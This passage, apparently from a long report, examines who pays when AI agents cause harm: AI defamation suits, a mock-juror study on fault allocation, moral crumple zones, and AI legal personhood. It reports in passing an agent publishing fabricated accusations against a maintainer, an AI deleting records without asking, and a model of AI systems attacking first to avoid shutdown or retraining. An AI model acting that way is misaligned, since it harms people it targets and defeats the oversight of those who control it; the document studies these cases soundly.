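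Colorado's rules are more precise than Europe's about sharing the cost but may be less generous to the victim. In Europe, when two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can recover all of it from either one, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. Colorado's law creates no such joint liability beyond what already exists, so an applicant may not recover the full amount if one defendant can't pay. The law also wouldn't cover the publication of an article about a moderator, because that isn't a consequential decision about a consumer.

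### Defamation when no human wrote the words

The natural claim over a hostile post is defamation. In American law, the claimant generally has to prove that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement harmed the claimant. Each element is more complicated when software wrote the statement.

In defamation law, publishing a statement means communicating it to at least one person other than its subject. A blog post qualifies once somebody else reads it, but a chatbot's answer may reach only the person who asked. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025 over its chatbot Bard, which he says produced false accusations that he had committed sexual assault. Google objected that he had not identified anyone else who saw or believed the statements. The Delaware Superior Court refused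 to dismiss the case on July 24, 2026 (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*, 2026). MJ Rathbun's operator could not have made Google's objection, because thousands of people were arguing about the post.

Readers would also have to take the statement as fact. Calling a moderator a "corrupt little tyrant" is mostly abuse, but a court can check a claim that the moderator took money from a bicycle brand. The agent's theory that Shambaugh felt threatened is closer to opinion, and the details it invented and presented as fact would be a better basis for a lawsuit.

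AI companies argue that they warn readers not to treat the output as fact. This argument helped OpenAI in *Walters v. OpenAI*. In 2023, a journalist named Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it wrote that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl realised the answer was wrong and never published it. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. It held that a reader in Riehl's position, who had been shown ChatGPT's warnings and had reasons to doubt the answer, could not reasonably have taken it as fact.

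Google has made a similar argument in a case in Illinois. James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results, stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Mealey's' *Google* (2026), Google told the judge that ordinary users would not believe the summaries conveyed facts, given the disclaimers. This argument is odd, because people consult the summaries to find out facts. The judge let part of the case go ahead in September 2026.

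An operator whose agent writes a blog would find it harder to rely on warnings, because someone who follows a link to a post hasn't accepted a chatbot's terms of use or seen the notice under its text box.

### Whose state of mind?

Fault is the hardest element because it depends on what somebody knew or should have known. A private individual usually has to show at least negligence. A public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

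The law already deals with organisations in which no one person knows everything. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Supreme Court held that actual malice had to exist in the minds of the people responsible for the publication. News stories in the paper's files contradicted an advertisement it had printed, but that wasn't enough to prove malice. By the same reasoning, correct information in an agent's notes wouldn't prove that its operator knew the post was false.

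An operator who never reads what an agent publishes may be negligent, but probably does not act with actual malice. That gives operators a reason not to read what their agents write about public figures. Courts can limit this incentive, because deliberately avoiding the truth can count as recklessness, though merely failing to check does not. A private victim has a stronger case, since letting software publish unread claims about named people looks like ordinary negligence.

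Walters also failed to prove fault. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the statement or acted recklessly. It didn't consider the company negligent, because OpenAI had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. Walters showed no financial loss either.

According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck has tried to show human intent behind the output by claiming that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its model. He says he learned this from the chatbot itself. Judge Meghan Adams called the theory "sensational" but declined to rule it out before the parties had exchanged evidence. At that stage, a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so the ruling gives little indication of his chances. A chatbot's account of its maker's motives is very weak evidence,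 for the same reasons that an agent's explanation of its own conduct is, so Starbuck will need documents or witnesses.

Keene relies on notice instead. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that his amended complaint of October 14 alleges the false summaries continued until at least late September, long after he told Google they were wrong. His argument then depends on the company's knowledge rather than the model's, because the company had read his complaint. Google had not yet responded in court, and these remain allegations. But the approach seems more promising than Starbuck's, and it would also work against an operator who kept an agent running after its target had objected, provided the target could reach the operator.

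These cases have produced few answers about liability so far. Starbuck also sued Meta, whose chatbot had said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but they settled in August 2025, so no court decided the case. In another suit against Google, a Minnesota company called LTL LED is seeking more than $100 million. It says customers cancelled contracts after a Google tool falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. If the cancellations are real, LTL LED has the evidence of loss that Walters lacked. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* notes that a federal court sent the case back to Minnesota's own courts in January 2026.

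A German court has gone further. UTS (2026) reports that the Munich Regional Court found Google directly responsible for AI summaries that wrongly linked two local publishers to scams, and temporarily ordered it to stop spreading the claims. The ruling is preliminary, and Google is challenging it. An order to stop is also easier to justify than damages, because German law does not require fault for such an order. It may be more useful than damages to many victims, provided there is someone the court can order to stop.

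### Suing over the cycling agent's post

Suppose the cycling agent falsely claims on its own blog that the moderator took money from a bicycle brand. The bicycle shop where the moderator works believes the claim and fires them. The blog is on a commercial hosting service in the United States, and nobody knows who runs the agent.

To identify the operator, the moderator would first sue an unnamed "Doe" and ask the court for a subpoena for the hosting service's account records. American courts don't grant this automatically because they protect anonymous speech. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court required claimants to try to notify the anonymous writer and to produce real evidence for the parts of the claim they could prove without knowing who the writer was. The moderator could provide that evidence with bank statements and a letter from the brand. Notifying the operator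 would be harder, because the blog's contact address may lead to an inbox that only the agent reads.

An operator who did see the notice could ask the court to block the subpoena, though such disputes can take a while. MLRC's *Digital Review* (2025) describes one involving social media users who had criticised immigration raids and named individual officers. A magistrate judge told Meta not to comply with subpoenas for the users' identities until the court had dealt with their challenge. The cycling agent's operator would be in a more awkward position than those users, because someone who denies that the words were theirs can't easily claim them as their own protected anonymous speech.

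If the court allows the subpoena, the host may have only an email address and the address of a rented server, so the moderator may need further subpoenas to find a name. The operator of MJ Rathbun had given the agent separate accounts, which would make an operator harder to trace. Meanwhile the time to sue is running out, and in California a claimant has only one year. The operator may live abroad or have no money, though an operator without money can still take down the post and publish a correction.

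Suing the hosting service would probably fail. Section 230 prevents American courts from treating a website as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and courts have applied it even when the site ignored a complaint. The moderator could argue that no person provided this information, because an agent wrote it. The host would reply that the operator was at least partly responsible for creating it, and that is enough under the statute. In the European Union, by contrast, a host can lose its protection if it knows about illegal content and does not act promptly.

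That leaves the model's developer, who is likely to have the most money. The moderator first has to find out which model wrote the post. The operator's records probably show this, so the moderator may have to unmask the operator first. The moderator's case would be stronger than Walters's in some ways, because the blog's readers never saw the developer's warnings, at least one of them believed the claim, and the moderator lost a job. Courts have not settled whether Section 230 protects a company whose own model wrote the post.

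But the operator's software published the post without review, so the developer, which only supplied the text, would say that the operator caused the harm. It could say this even in California, where it could not blame the model's autonomy. The moderator would also have to show that the developer was careless, perhaps because the model readily invented accusations against named people and the developer had done little about it. Proving that would take internal documents and expert witnesses, which a dismissed shop assistant probably couldn't afford.

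The moderator should still write to the hosting service before doing any of this. The service has no duty to remove the post, but its terms of use probably allow it to.

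## Does blaming the agent change what a victim recovers?

Even if the moderator gets an operator and a developer into court, the jurors may think the agent deserves much of the blame. The agent isn't a defendant and can't pay, so the jurors have to assign its share of the fault to somebody else. If some of it goes to the victim, the victim recovers less. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, published in November 2026, tested this with 199 Americans acting as mock jurors.

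### Dividing the fault twice

The researchers first taught participants a simplified test of negligence, based on reasonable care, causation and foreseeability. Each participant then judged two of four stories in which somebody accidentally caused a $100,000 loss.

| Story | What happened | Verdicts putting some fault on the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers. The author loses a book deal. | 40% |
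| Data loss | A restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix a slow website on a server shared with a neighbour's shop. It deletes the shop's records without asking. | 37% |
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with AI and other software and posts the recordings. A scammer uses one to get a ransom from the influencer's husband. | 16% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI system's warning to see a doctor and takes a friend's advice to fast. He ends up in hospital. | 10% |

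In the paper, the "deployer" is the company that built the AI system and put it into service, so it is also a developer. The "user" is the person who prompted the system, roughly an operator.

Participants divided 100 points of fault among the victim, the company, the user and the AI. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the points again among the other three. Participants could see their earlier answers, so any changes were not due to forgetting them.

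In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI in at least one story. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for deleting the shop's records and did not blame the company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35% but added that it could delete files only if the company's settings allowed it. Critics of the symmetric framing worry about the first kind of reasoning, in which people overlook the company that built the agent because the agent's role is more visible.

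Participants who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were hardly more likely to blame the AI. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with ratings of agency and 0.11 with ratings of experience, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Participants rated the systems they used themselves, so blame could still be more closely linked to how humanlike the story's system seemed. But they blamed the AI much more often when the company's system had contributed to the harm, which suggests that they were responding to what it did rather than acting on a general belief that machines have minds.

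### Where should the AI's share go?

To say that blame has leaked, we need to know where it should have gone. The paper uses two benchmarks.

The absolute benchmark assigns the AI's whole share to the company and leaves the victim's and the user's shares unchanged. Courts often treat an employee's fault this way. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that the paper cites, the jury found an employee 19% at fault and the employer 45%, and the court held the employer responsible for the combined 64%.

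The proportional benchmark preserves the ratios between the victim's, the company's and the user's shares of fault. If the AI had 15 of the 100 points of fault, the others had 85, so each of their shares is multiplied by 100/85 to bring the total back to 100. American courts commonly do something similar when a defendant can't pay. In a California case, two defendants with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80% because the others were insolvent.

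Three participants divided the fault for the leaked manuscript the same way in the first round but gave very different answers in the second. Each had first assigned 10 points to the author, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor who had uploaded the novel, and 15 to the AI.

| What the juror did with the AI's 15 points | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave them all to the company | 10 | 55 | 35 |
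| Raised everyone in proportion | 12 | 47 | 41 |
| Raised the victim and user, and lowered the company | 25 | 30 | 45 |

The juror who gave everything to the company matched the absolute benchmark, so no blame leaked. The juror who raised everyone's share proportionally leaked 8 points by that benchmark (2 to the victim and 6 to the user) but none by the proportional one, and explained that "the people and company involved should share that responsibility".

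The juror who lowered the company's share leaked blame to the victim and the user by both measures. Together they gained 25 points, 15 from the AI and 10 from the company. The proportional benchmark would have left the victim with 11.8 points and the user with 41.2, about 17 fewer in total than the juror gave them.

Participants had put some fault on the AI in 97 verdicts. By the absolute benchmark, blame leaked in 71 of these (73%). It went only to the victim in 23, only to the user in 31, and to both in 17. The proportional benchmark can't be used for the two verdicts in which the AI had all the fault. By that benchmark, blame leaked in 26 of the other 95 verdicts (27%), and some of it went to the victim in 13 of those 26.

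The 73% figure overstates the problem because the absolute benchmark assumes that the AI's conduct always belongs to the company. About a quarter of the 97 verdicts came from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, in which the researchers told participants that the company did not contribute to the harm. Jurors who declined to shift the AI's fault to the company in those stories were following the facts. The proportional benchmark has the opposite weakness, because it treats the AI as an unrelated party that can't pay, even when the company built the AI and could have made it ask before deleting anything.

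### What the leak costs

Under comparative negligence, a court reduces the victim's damages by the victim's share of the fault. On a loss of $100,000, the victim would recover the following amounts under the three verdicts, assuming each defendant pays only for its own share.

| What the juror did | Company pays | User pays | Victim recovers | Under contributory negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
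| Gave the AI's points to the company | $55,000 | $35,000 | $90,000 | $0 |
| Raised everyone in proportion | $47,000 | $41,000 | $88,000 | $0 |
| Lowered the company's share | $30,000 | $45,000 | $75,000 | $0 |

The author therefore recovers $15,000 less under the juror who lowered the company's share than under the one who gave the company all the AI's points, and the company pays $25,000 less, though both jurors agreed about everyone's fault in the first round. The author loses $2,000 under the proportional juror, so removing the AI can reduce a victim's recovery even when the juror hasn't changed their mind about how the people compare in fault.

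Under contributory negligence, a victim who was at all at fault recovers nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Contributory Negligence and Apportionment of Fault* gives the example of a jaywalking pedestrian hit by a careless driver. The author in the manuscript story would recover nothing under any of the three jurors' allocations, and the 10 points of fault from the first round would already have barred recovery. Leakage matters most under this rule when the victim starts with no fault. A blameless author would be entitled to $100,000, but would get nothing if a juror moved a single point of fault from the AI to the author.

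Few places still have such a strict rule. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Contributory Negligence/Comparative Fault Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a law firm's chart last updated in June 2026, lists Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia, which makes an exception for pedestrians and cyclists. Most states use comparative negligence with a cutoff, which reduces recovery by the victim's share of the fault and bars it once that share reaches half or, in some states, exceeds half. In those states, a victim with a $100,000 loss would recover $55,000 if 45% at fault, but nothing if 51% at fault. Louisiana adopted a cutoff in January 2026, and New York adopted one in May for some injury claims after car accidents.

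California has no cutoff, but its ban on blaming an AI's autonomy resembles the second round of the experiment. A company that can't blame its agent has more reason to blame the victim or the user, and the law still allows it to do so.

In a third round, participants learned how the law converts fault into money and used a calculator that showed the result as they entered their percentages. Some learned only rules that adjust payments gradually, while others learned one with a sharp cutoff. Very few changed their percentages to help a victim avoid a cutoff. Only 10 of 258 verdicts under the sharp rules crossed the cutoff in either direction, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. One participant lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to qualify for damages, but otherwise gave almost the same explanation as before. So we can't count on jurors to undo the effects of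 leakage when they see how much it costs the victim.

### How far to trust the result

The experiment's main weakness is that no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. Some participants would probably have changed their answers just from reading the story again, so the study can't show how much of the change was due to removing the AI. Some participants did mention the removal directly in their explanations, including one who gave the AI's share to its maker because "its creator should bear the burden".

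The percentages also count how many verdicts shifted fault to the victim, not how many points or dollars shifted, so a juror who moves two points to the victim can count the same as one who moves fifteen. Most verdicts assigned no fault to the AI. Of all 389 verdicts the researchers analysed, about 10% moved fault from the AI to the victim by the absolute benchmark and about 3% by the proportional one.

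A real verdict form wouldn't list the AI, and asking participants about its fault may have encouraged them to find some. Participants also read a paragraph and answered alone, while real jurors hear witnesses and lawyers and then deliberate together. All of them had at least a bachelor's degree, which is not true of most juries.

The stories also differ from the disputes over software maintainers. They involve accidents, while whoever wrote the attack on Shambaugh meant to criticise him. A court might not divide the fault in a defamation claim, since contributory negligence is a defence to ordinary negligence. The stories also keep the company and the user separate, but a hobbyist who runs OpenClaw at home both puts the agent into service and instructs it. If a juror moved fault from MJ Rathbun to the operator, that would count as leakage to the user under the paper's approach, even though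 the fault arguably belonged with the operator, who had set the agent up. Moving fault to the victim is much harder to justify, because a juror who learns that an AI can't be liable has learned nothing new about what the victim did.

### The nearest human

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which blame also moved towards people. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. This harms the person but protects the system's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

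One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors, so the automation handed much of its control back to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated aircraft. One pilot raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled. The official report also discussed training and the feedback the plane's systems gave the crew, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but hadn't yet replaced the ones on this plane.

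In these accidents, people tended to treat the machine as faultless and blame the operator. The mock jurors, by contrast, blamed the machine when the law allowed it, and otherwise often assigned some of its fault to the user. Elish studied news coverage and public perceptions, mainly in the United States, rather than verdicts. She thinks such perceptions can influence formal decisions, and that people who believe they were at fault may not use their legal rights. A victim who accepts the blame may therefore never sue, and experiments on jurors would not detect that loss.

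The pattern isn't universal. In the 1980s, a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that by the time the public learned of the accidents, investigators had spent months on them and had traced the fault to the manufacturer. She expects moral crumple zones mostly right after a widely publicised accident.

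MJ Rathbun's operator doesn't fit the description well, because they controlled nearly everything that mattered before the post. The Amazon engineer whose broad permissions the company blamed for an outage fits better. So would an operator whose employer made them approve hundreds of an agent's messages a day, because they would be formally responsible for every message without having time to read them all. An approval step can protect strangers from an agent, but it may also make the operator a convenient person to blame, unless they have few enough messages to check properly.

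### Making either defendant pay for both

*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* proposes that American legislators apply joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause a harm that can't be divided. The victim could then collect the full award from any defendant who was at fault, as under Europe's new rules on defective products.

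The rule for dividing liability matters when a defendant can't pay. Suppose the editor who uploaded the manuscript has no money. If each defendant owes only its own share, the author collects $30,000 under the verdict that lowered the company's share. With joint and several liability, the author can collect the whole $75,000 from the company, so shifting fault to the editor no longer reduces what the author recovers.

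But the author still loses the 15 points assigned to the author. The paper concedes that its proposal doesn't help when blame shifts only to the victim. It also doesn't help against a company that wasn't at fault. The proposal mainly protects victims from defendants who can't pay, which would be worth considering even if no juror ever blamed an AI.

Jurors might invent a little fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid. The paper's evidence on this is mildly reassuring. Learning about joint and several liability raised the share of verdicts that found the company at fault by an estimated 0.6 percentage points, though the true effect could plausibly be as large as 7.5. But the stories never said which defendants could pay, although the practice questions did mention rich companies and penniless users. A real jury choosing between a famous AI company and a hobbyist would know who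 could pay without being told.

The rule can also be harsh. A company with 1% of the fault may have to pay almost the entire loss, and the paper accepts that this could burden small developers and slow their work. The rule applies to users too, so if the AI company went bankrupt, an operator with 35% of the fault who owned a house could owe the full $90,000. Nevada and Oregon, for example, have made exceptions of this kind for certain toxic spills, but the Colorado General Assembly declined to create new joint and several liability in its 2026 law on automated decisions.

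The Regulatory Review's *AI Providers Should Not Be Liable for Users' Securities Violations* objects to holding AI companies uniformly liable for what users do, since a user who prompts a system to break the law may be using it abnormally. This objection is weaker against the paper's proposal, which applies only to a company that was itself careless. Proving that carelessness may be the harder problem. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* suggests adding a malfunction doctrine to negligence law for models that behave much as a human wrongdoer would. In product liability, such a doctrine lets a claimant use the malfunction itself as evidence of a defect, without identifying exactly what went wrong inside the product.

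A more direct remedy for leakage would be to let jurors assign a share of fault to the AI and have the court add it to the company's, as the Pennsylvania court did with the employee's share. All three verdicts on the manuscript would then be worth $90,000, because no juror would have to assign the AI's 15 points to someone else. Legislators would have to authorise this, since an AI has no legal duties to breach. They would also have to decide who bears the AI's share when a hobbyist runs free software on another company's model.

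## Should the law let AI agents sue and be sued?

If the cycling agent had legal personhood, the moderator could name it as a defendant and a jury could assign it a share of the fault. Whether the moderator would collect more money depends on what else comes with personhood.

### Powers that come apart

Legal persons don't all hold the same rights and duties. A toddler can own a house but can't sell it, while a company can do both but can't vote. The book *Legal Personhood* points out that legal systems have also denied full personhood to some human beings, chiefly slaves and women. Under the old English common law, a wife generally couldn't make contracts or sue in her own name, but a court could convict her of murder.

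*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) says there is little doubt that a state could give AI systems some kind of legal personality. Legislators could let people sue an agent without letting the agent sue anyone, or let it hold money without letting it borrow. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) recommend separating rights and responsibilities in this way, based on which would be useful to attach to a given system. They think that debating what the system really is won't help.

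That approach seems right for deciding who pays a debt. But Leibo and colleagues extend it to persons in general, including moral ones, where it is much less convincing. Slaves were persons even though their owners found it very useful to deny that they were.

### What companies and ships have

A company can sue and be sued without a court asking whether it has a mind. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) counts this as an advantage of giving AI systems a similar legal status, because legislators could choose the systems' rights and duties without first settling deep questions about machines, such as whether they have minds.

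Ships are an even clearer case. Leibo and colleagues describe how a claimant can sue the ship itself under maritime law. The authorities arrest it in port, and if the owner doesn't come to court and satisfy the claim, the court can sell the ship or its cargo to pay the judgment. The rule exists because owners are often abroad or hidden behind a chain of companies. (American courts treat the ship as the defendant. English courts have since 1998 regarded such a claim as really one against the owners.)

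Suing a ship works because the ship is valuable and can't leave the harbour, so an owner who wants it back has to send a lawyer. A company has assets too, and directors who can lose their jobs or go to prison. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017, with human guardians to speak for it, though the river isn't expected to pay damages.

MJ Rathbun had nothing comparable. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI's operating money or "arrest" its core software. Arresting a copy of OpenClaw would achieve little, because the program is free and the operator could have another copy running the same day. Seizing money would work better, provided the agent has some.

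Their best example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own server and keeps running for years after its owner has died. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody else to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes excluding such agents instead. Under its scheme, every obligation belongs to an existing legal person, an agent without a clear owner can't register, and an agent that loses its owner loses its authority when its credentials expire. Systems that follow the scheme then refuse to deal with it. But the agent could keep operating wherever nobody checks its credentials, and any assets a court could seize from it would help its victims.

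Even then, the court might not need to make the agent a legal person. American courts already hear cases against money, such as *United States v. $124,700 in U.S. Currency* (2006), in which the defendant was cash that police had found in a rented car.

### Trustees and go-betweens

The legal scholar Lawrence Solum gave the idea its first extended treatment in 1992, when he asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI couldn't compensate anyone if it managed the property badly. Solum replied that it could be insured. He used the example mainly to test theories of personhood and did not think the machines of 1992 were ready for the job.

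Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in their 2011 book *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* that the law could treat software as the legal agent of whoever uses it, without first making it a person. Roman slaves were a precedent, since they had no legal personhood but could make contracts that bound their masters. Under this approach, the conference organisers in Davos would have a contract with Sebastian Heyneman if his AI agent had acted within its authority. If it had exceeded that authority, they might have no contract with anyone, which would protect operators but leave everyone who deals with their software at risk.

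Chopra and White thought full personhood might come later. Their more modest proposal keeps a person or company behind every contract, so it gives little support to treating the agent as a party in its own right.

### Something to lose

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems should be given rights to protect people. They are concerned with future systems that are at least as capable as humans and have different goals from ours. Under present law, such a system would be its owner's property. An owner who noticed that its goals differed would switch it off or retrain it, and a system that foresaw this would have a reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

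Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't help, because it expects to be switched off and has nothing else to lose. Humans would give up a lot by keeping a promise never to switch it off, so the AI would have reason to doubt the promise. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AIs rights to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. An AI could then invent a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. They expect both sides to keep such bargains, because both benefit from each trade and a court can enforce it.

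In their model, a side that attacks an unprepared opponent gets 5,000 points and ends the game, while a completed trade gives each side 3 points. After 1,667 trades, each side has more points than it would have gained by making such an attack at the start.

Salib and Goldstein reach that result without discounting, the preference for having things sooner, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed. But if each trade is worth 0.1% less to the parties than the one before, an endless series of trades adds up to only 3,000 points, and the total from peace never matches the gain from attacking. The numbers are illustrative, so this doesn't refute the idea, but it does mean that rights would keep the peace only between fairly patient parties. Salib and Goldstein accept that each side would still attack if it expected the other to, and that an AI powerful enough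 to fight without loss, with nothing to gain from trade, would have no reason to hold back.

Their proposal does address the earlier problem that perhaps nothing a forum does counts as a consequence for an agent. A court could fine an AI that owned property, and fine it more for a worse offence. If the AI changed its conduct to keep its money, it would come closer to being accountable in Bovens's sense than any agent does now.

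But this argument doesn't support making today's agents parties. Salib and Goldstein think the best time to grant the rights may be as soon as AI systems can use them to their own benefit. They compare present systems to children, because both sometimes agree to foolish bargains, and the law usually lets children cancel their contracts.

### Shells

Bryson, Diamantis and Grant reached the opposite conclusion in *Of, For, and By the People* (2017). They argued that the difficulty of holding "electronic persons" to account when they violate other people's rights outweighs the "highly precarious moral interests" that personhood might protect. One of their main worries is that people would take risks through an electronic person and leave it with the debts.

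Separate legal personhood can protect even governments from the debts of an organization they set up. The International Tin Council, which more than twenty governments had set up to support the price of tin, ran out of money in 1985 owing hundreds of millions of pounds. In 1989, Britain's highest court held that the creditors could not collect from the governments, because the Council was a separate legal person.

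Adam Schiavi, a doctor and bioethicist at Johns Hopkins, uses the matplotlib case to give a similar warning in Undark's *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*. Schiavi argues that even limited personhood would permit "responsibility laundering", in which people say the agent did it, not them. Schiavi would instead require a publicly named "human-of-record" for each agent. This person would set limits on what the agent may do and to whom, could switch it off at any time, and would have to answer for it even when it exceeded those limits.

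Supporters of personhood can reply, as List does, that making a company a legal person doesn't absolve its directors. Courts sometimes hold owners liable for abusing a company's separate status, and a statute on AI agents could make operators liable from the start. That would prevent most of the abuse, but it would also make the agent's personhood nearly redundant, because the victim would rely on the operator to pay.

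Salib and Goldstein could also reply that they mean an AI that manages its own affairs, not one that a human uses as a front. But the two are hard to tell apart. Any operator facing a large debt would have a reason to say that the agent had acted independently, and MJ Rathbun's operator said something close to that without being sued.

Schiavi's proposal has its own enforcement problem. An operator who wants to stay anonymous won't volunteer to be the human-of-record, so the rule would depend on platforms turning away agents without one.

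### A $500 defendant

Suppose the moderator who lost a job over the cycling agent's false post proves a loss of $50,000. Suppose also that the agent is a legal person with $500 in its own account. The table excludes legal fees and assumes that a court can seize everything the defendants own.

| Who has to pay | Moderator recovers | Moderator's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | $500 | $49,500 |
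| The agent and an operator with $20,000 | $20,500 | $29,500 |
| The agent and an operator with $100,000 | $50,000 | $0 |
| The agent alone, with compulsory insurance covering $50,000 | $50,000 | $0 |

If the agent alone is liable, the moderator would be foolish to sue, since a lawyer would cost more than the agent's $500. If the operator is liable too, the moderator can also collect from the operator, up to what the operator has. But the agent's $500 presumably came from the operator, so the moderator could reach the same $20,500 under present law by suing a careless operator. Making the agent a legal person helps only if the operator isn't liable, for example because they took every reasonable precaution, in which case the moderator gets $500 instead of nothing.

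Insurance is the only arrangement in the table that pays in full whether or not the operator has money, and it doesn't require making the agent a legal person. Most countries require drivers to insure their cars without treating the cars as legal persons. An insurer might also refuse to cover an agent that publishes without approval, which would do more to prevent the next false post than a judgment against the agent.

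If one agent in a thousand caused a $50,000 loss each year, the insurer would need to charge $50 a year per agent, plus its costs. Nobody knows the real rate. An operator who hides from lawsuits will probably not buy insurance either, so victims of uninsured agents would need a common fund, like the ones many countries have for victims of uninsured drivers.

*Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), a post on Solum's Legal Theory Blog, presents a paper by Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank that identifies two further problems. An AI entity costs almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many entities and put very little money in each. If the operator runs a hundred agents holding $500 each, the moderator can collect from only one. Zucca proposes adding up liability across entities under common control, which would give the moderator access to all hundred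 accounts, a total of $50,000.

The other problem is that many entities may run on the same model, so a single defect could affect them all at once. If all hundred agents each caused a $50,000 loss in the same week, the victims would lose $5 million in total, and sharing the accounts would again give each victim $500. An insurer that had charged $50 per agent would have collected $5,000 to cover the claims. Zucca therefore also wants developers to be liable for harm from defects in their models and to hold enough capital to pay for it. So even a design meant to make limited liability for AI entities workable depends heavily on the companies behind them.

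### Europe's electronic persons

In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider several options, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. It also suggested creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated autonomous robots, which would be responsible for making good any damage they caused. The resolution had no legal force, since the Commission proposes EU legislation.

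In April 2018, more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics published an open letter against the idea. They wrote that Parliament had overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do. They also rejected the comparison with companies, because people represent and direct a company. The first objection is weaker now, because AI agents can do much that no robot could do in 2018. The second still holds. The cycling agent has nobody to represent it in court unless its operator appears, and the moderator could then sue the operator.

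The Commission never proposed electronic personhood. An expert group it appointed advised in 2019 that the status was unnecessary because harm from autonomous technology could generally be traced in law to existing persons or companies. Parliament agreed in an October 2020 resolution. The EU's 2024 product liability rules make manufacturers liable without changing the machine's legal status.

### Laws against AI personhood

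Some American states have ruled out AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022 with a law that also covers animals, objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a similar bill. The Kentucky legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

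Some researchers also support these laws. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) argue that personhood for the most advanced AI systems would be unjustified and disastrous. They think current systems are unlikely to be conscious, and that even if they were, their swarm-like nature would make their consciousness the wrong kind for personhood. Their recommendations include keeping AI under the control of natural persons and requiring registration.

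A ban on legal personhood for AI does little to help someone in Shambaugh's position, because MJ Rathbun already had none. It also may not stop AI systems from acting through legal persons. The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that under some American company statutes, a founder could set up a limited liability company, let software direct it and then withdraw, leaving the company with no human members.

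A ban also doesn't determine who has to pay. The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026) describes a case in which the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of giving legal advice without a licence. In asking the court to dismiss the case, OpenAI wrote that "ChatGPT is not a person" and has no legal knowledge or skill. Air Canada had argued in effect that its chatbot was a separate entity. The two companies took opposite views of what a chatbot is, but each used its view to argue against its own liability.

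The other half of Camuel's bill may therefore matter more. It is meant to ensure that people can't escape criminal responsibility just because they used AI to commit a crime (Buczek, 2026, *Kentucky lawmaker wants to ensure AI cannot shield criminals from responsibility*). California has already adopted a similar rule for civil claims, without having to decide whether AI systems could ever be persons.

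The Law Commission of England and Wales has left the question open. In a July 2025 discussion paper, it raised legal personality for AI as a radical option that might fill gaps in liability, and noted the danger that developers would use it to avoid liability themselves. The paper was meant to start a debate and proposed no reforms, so English law has not changed on this point.

### Agents at the courthouse

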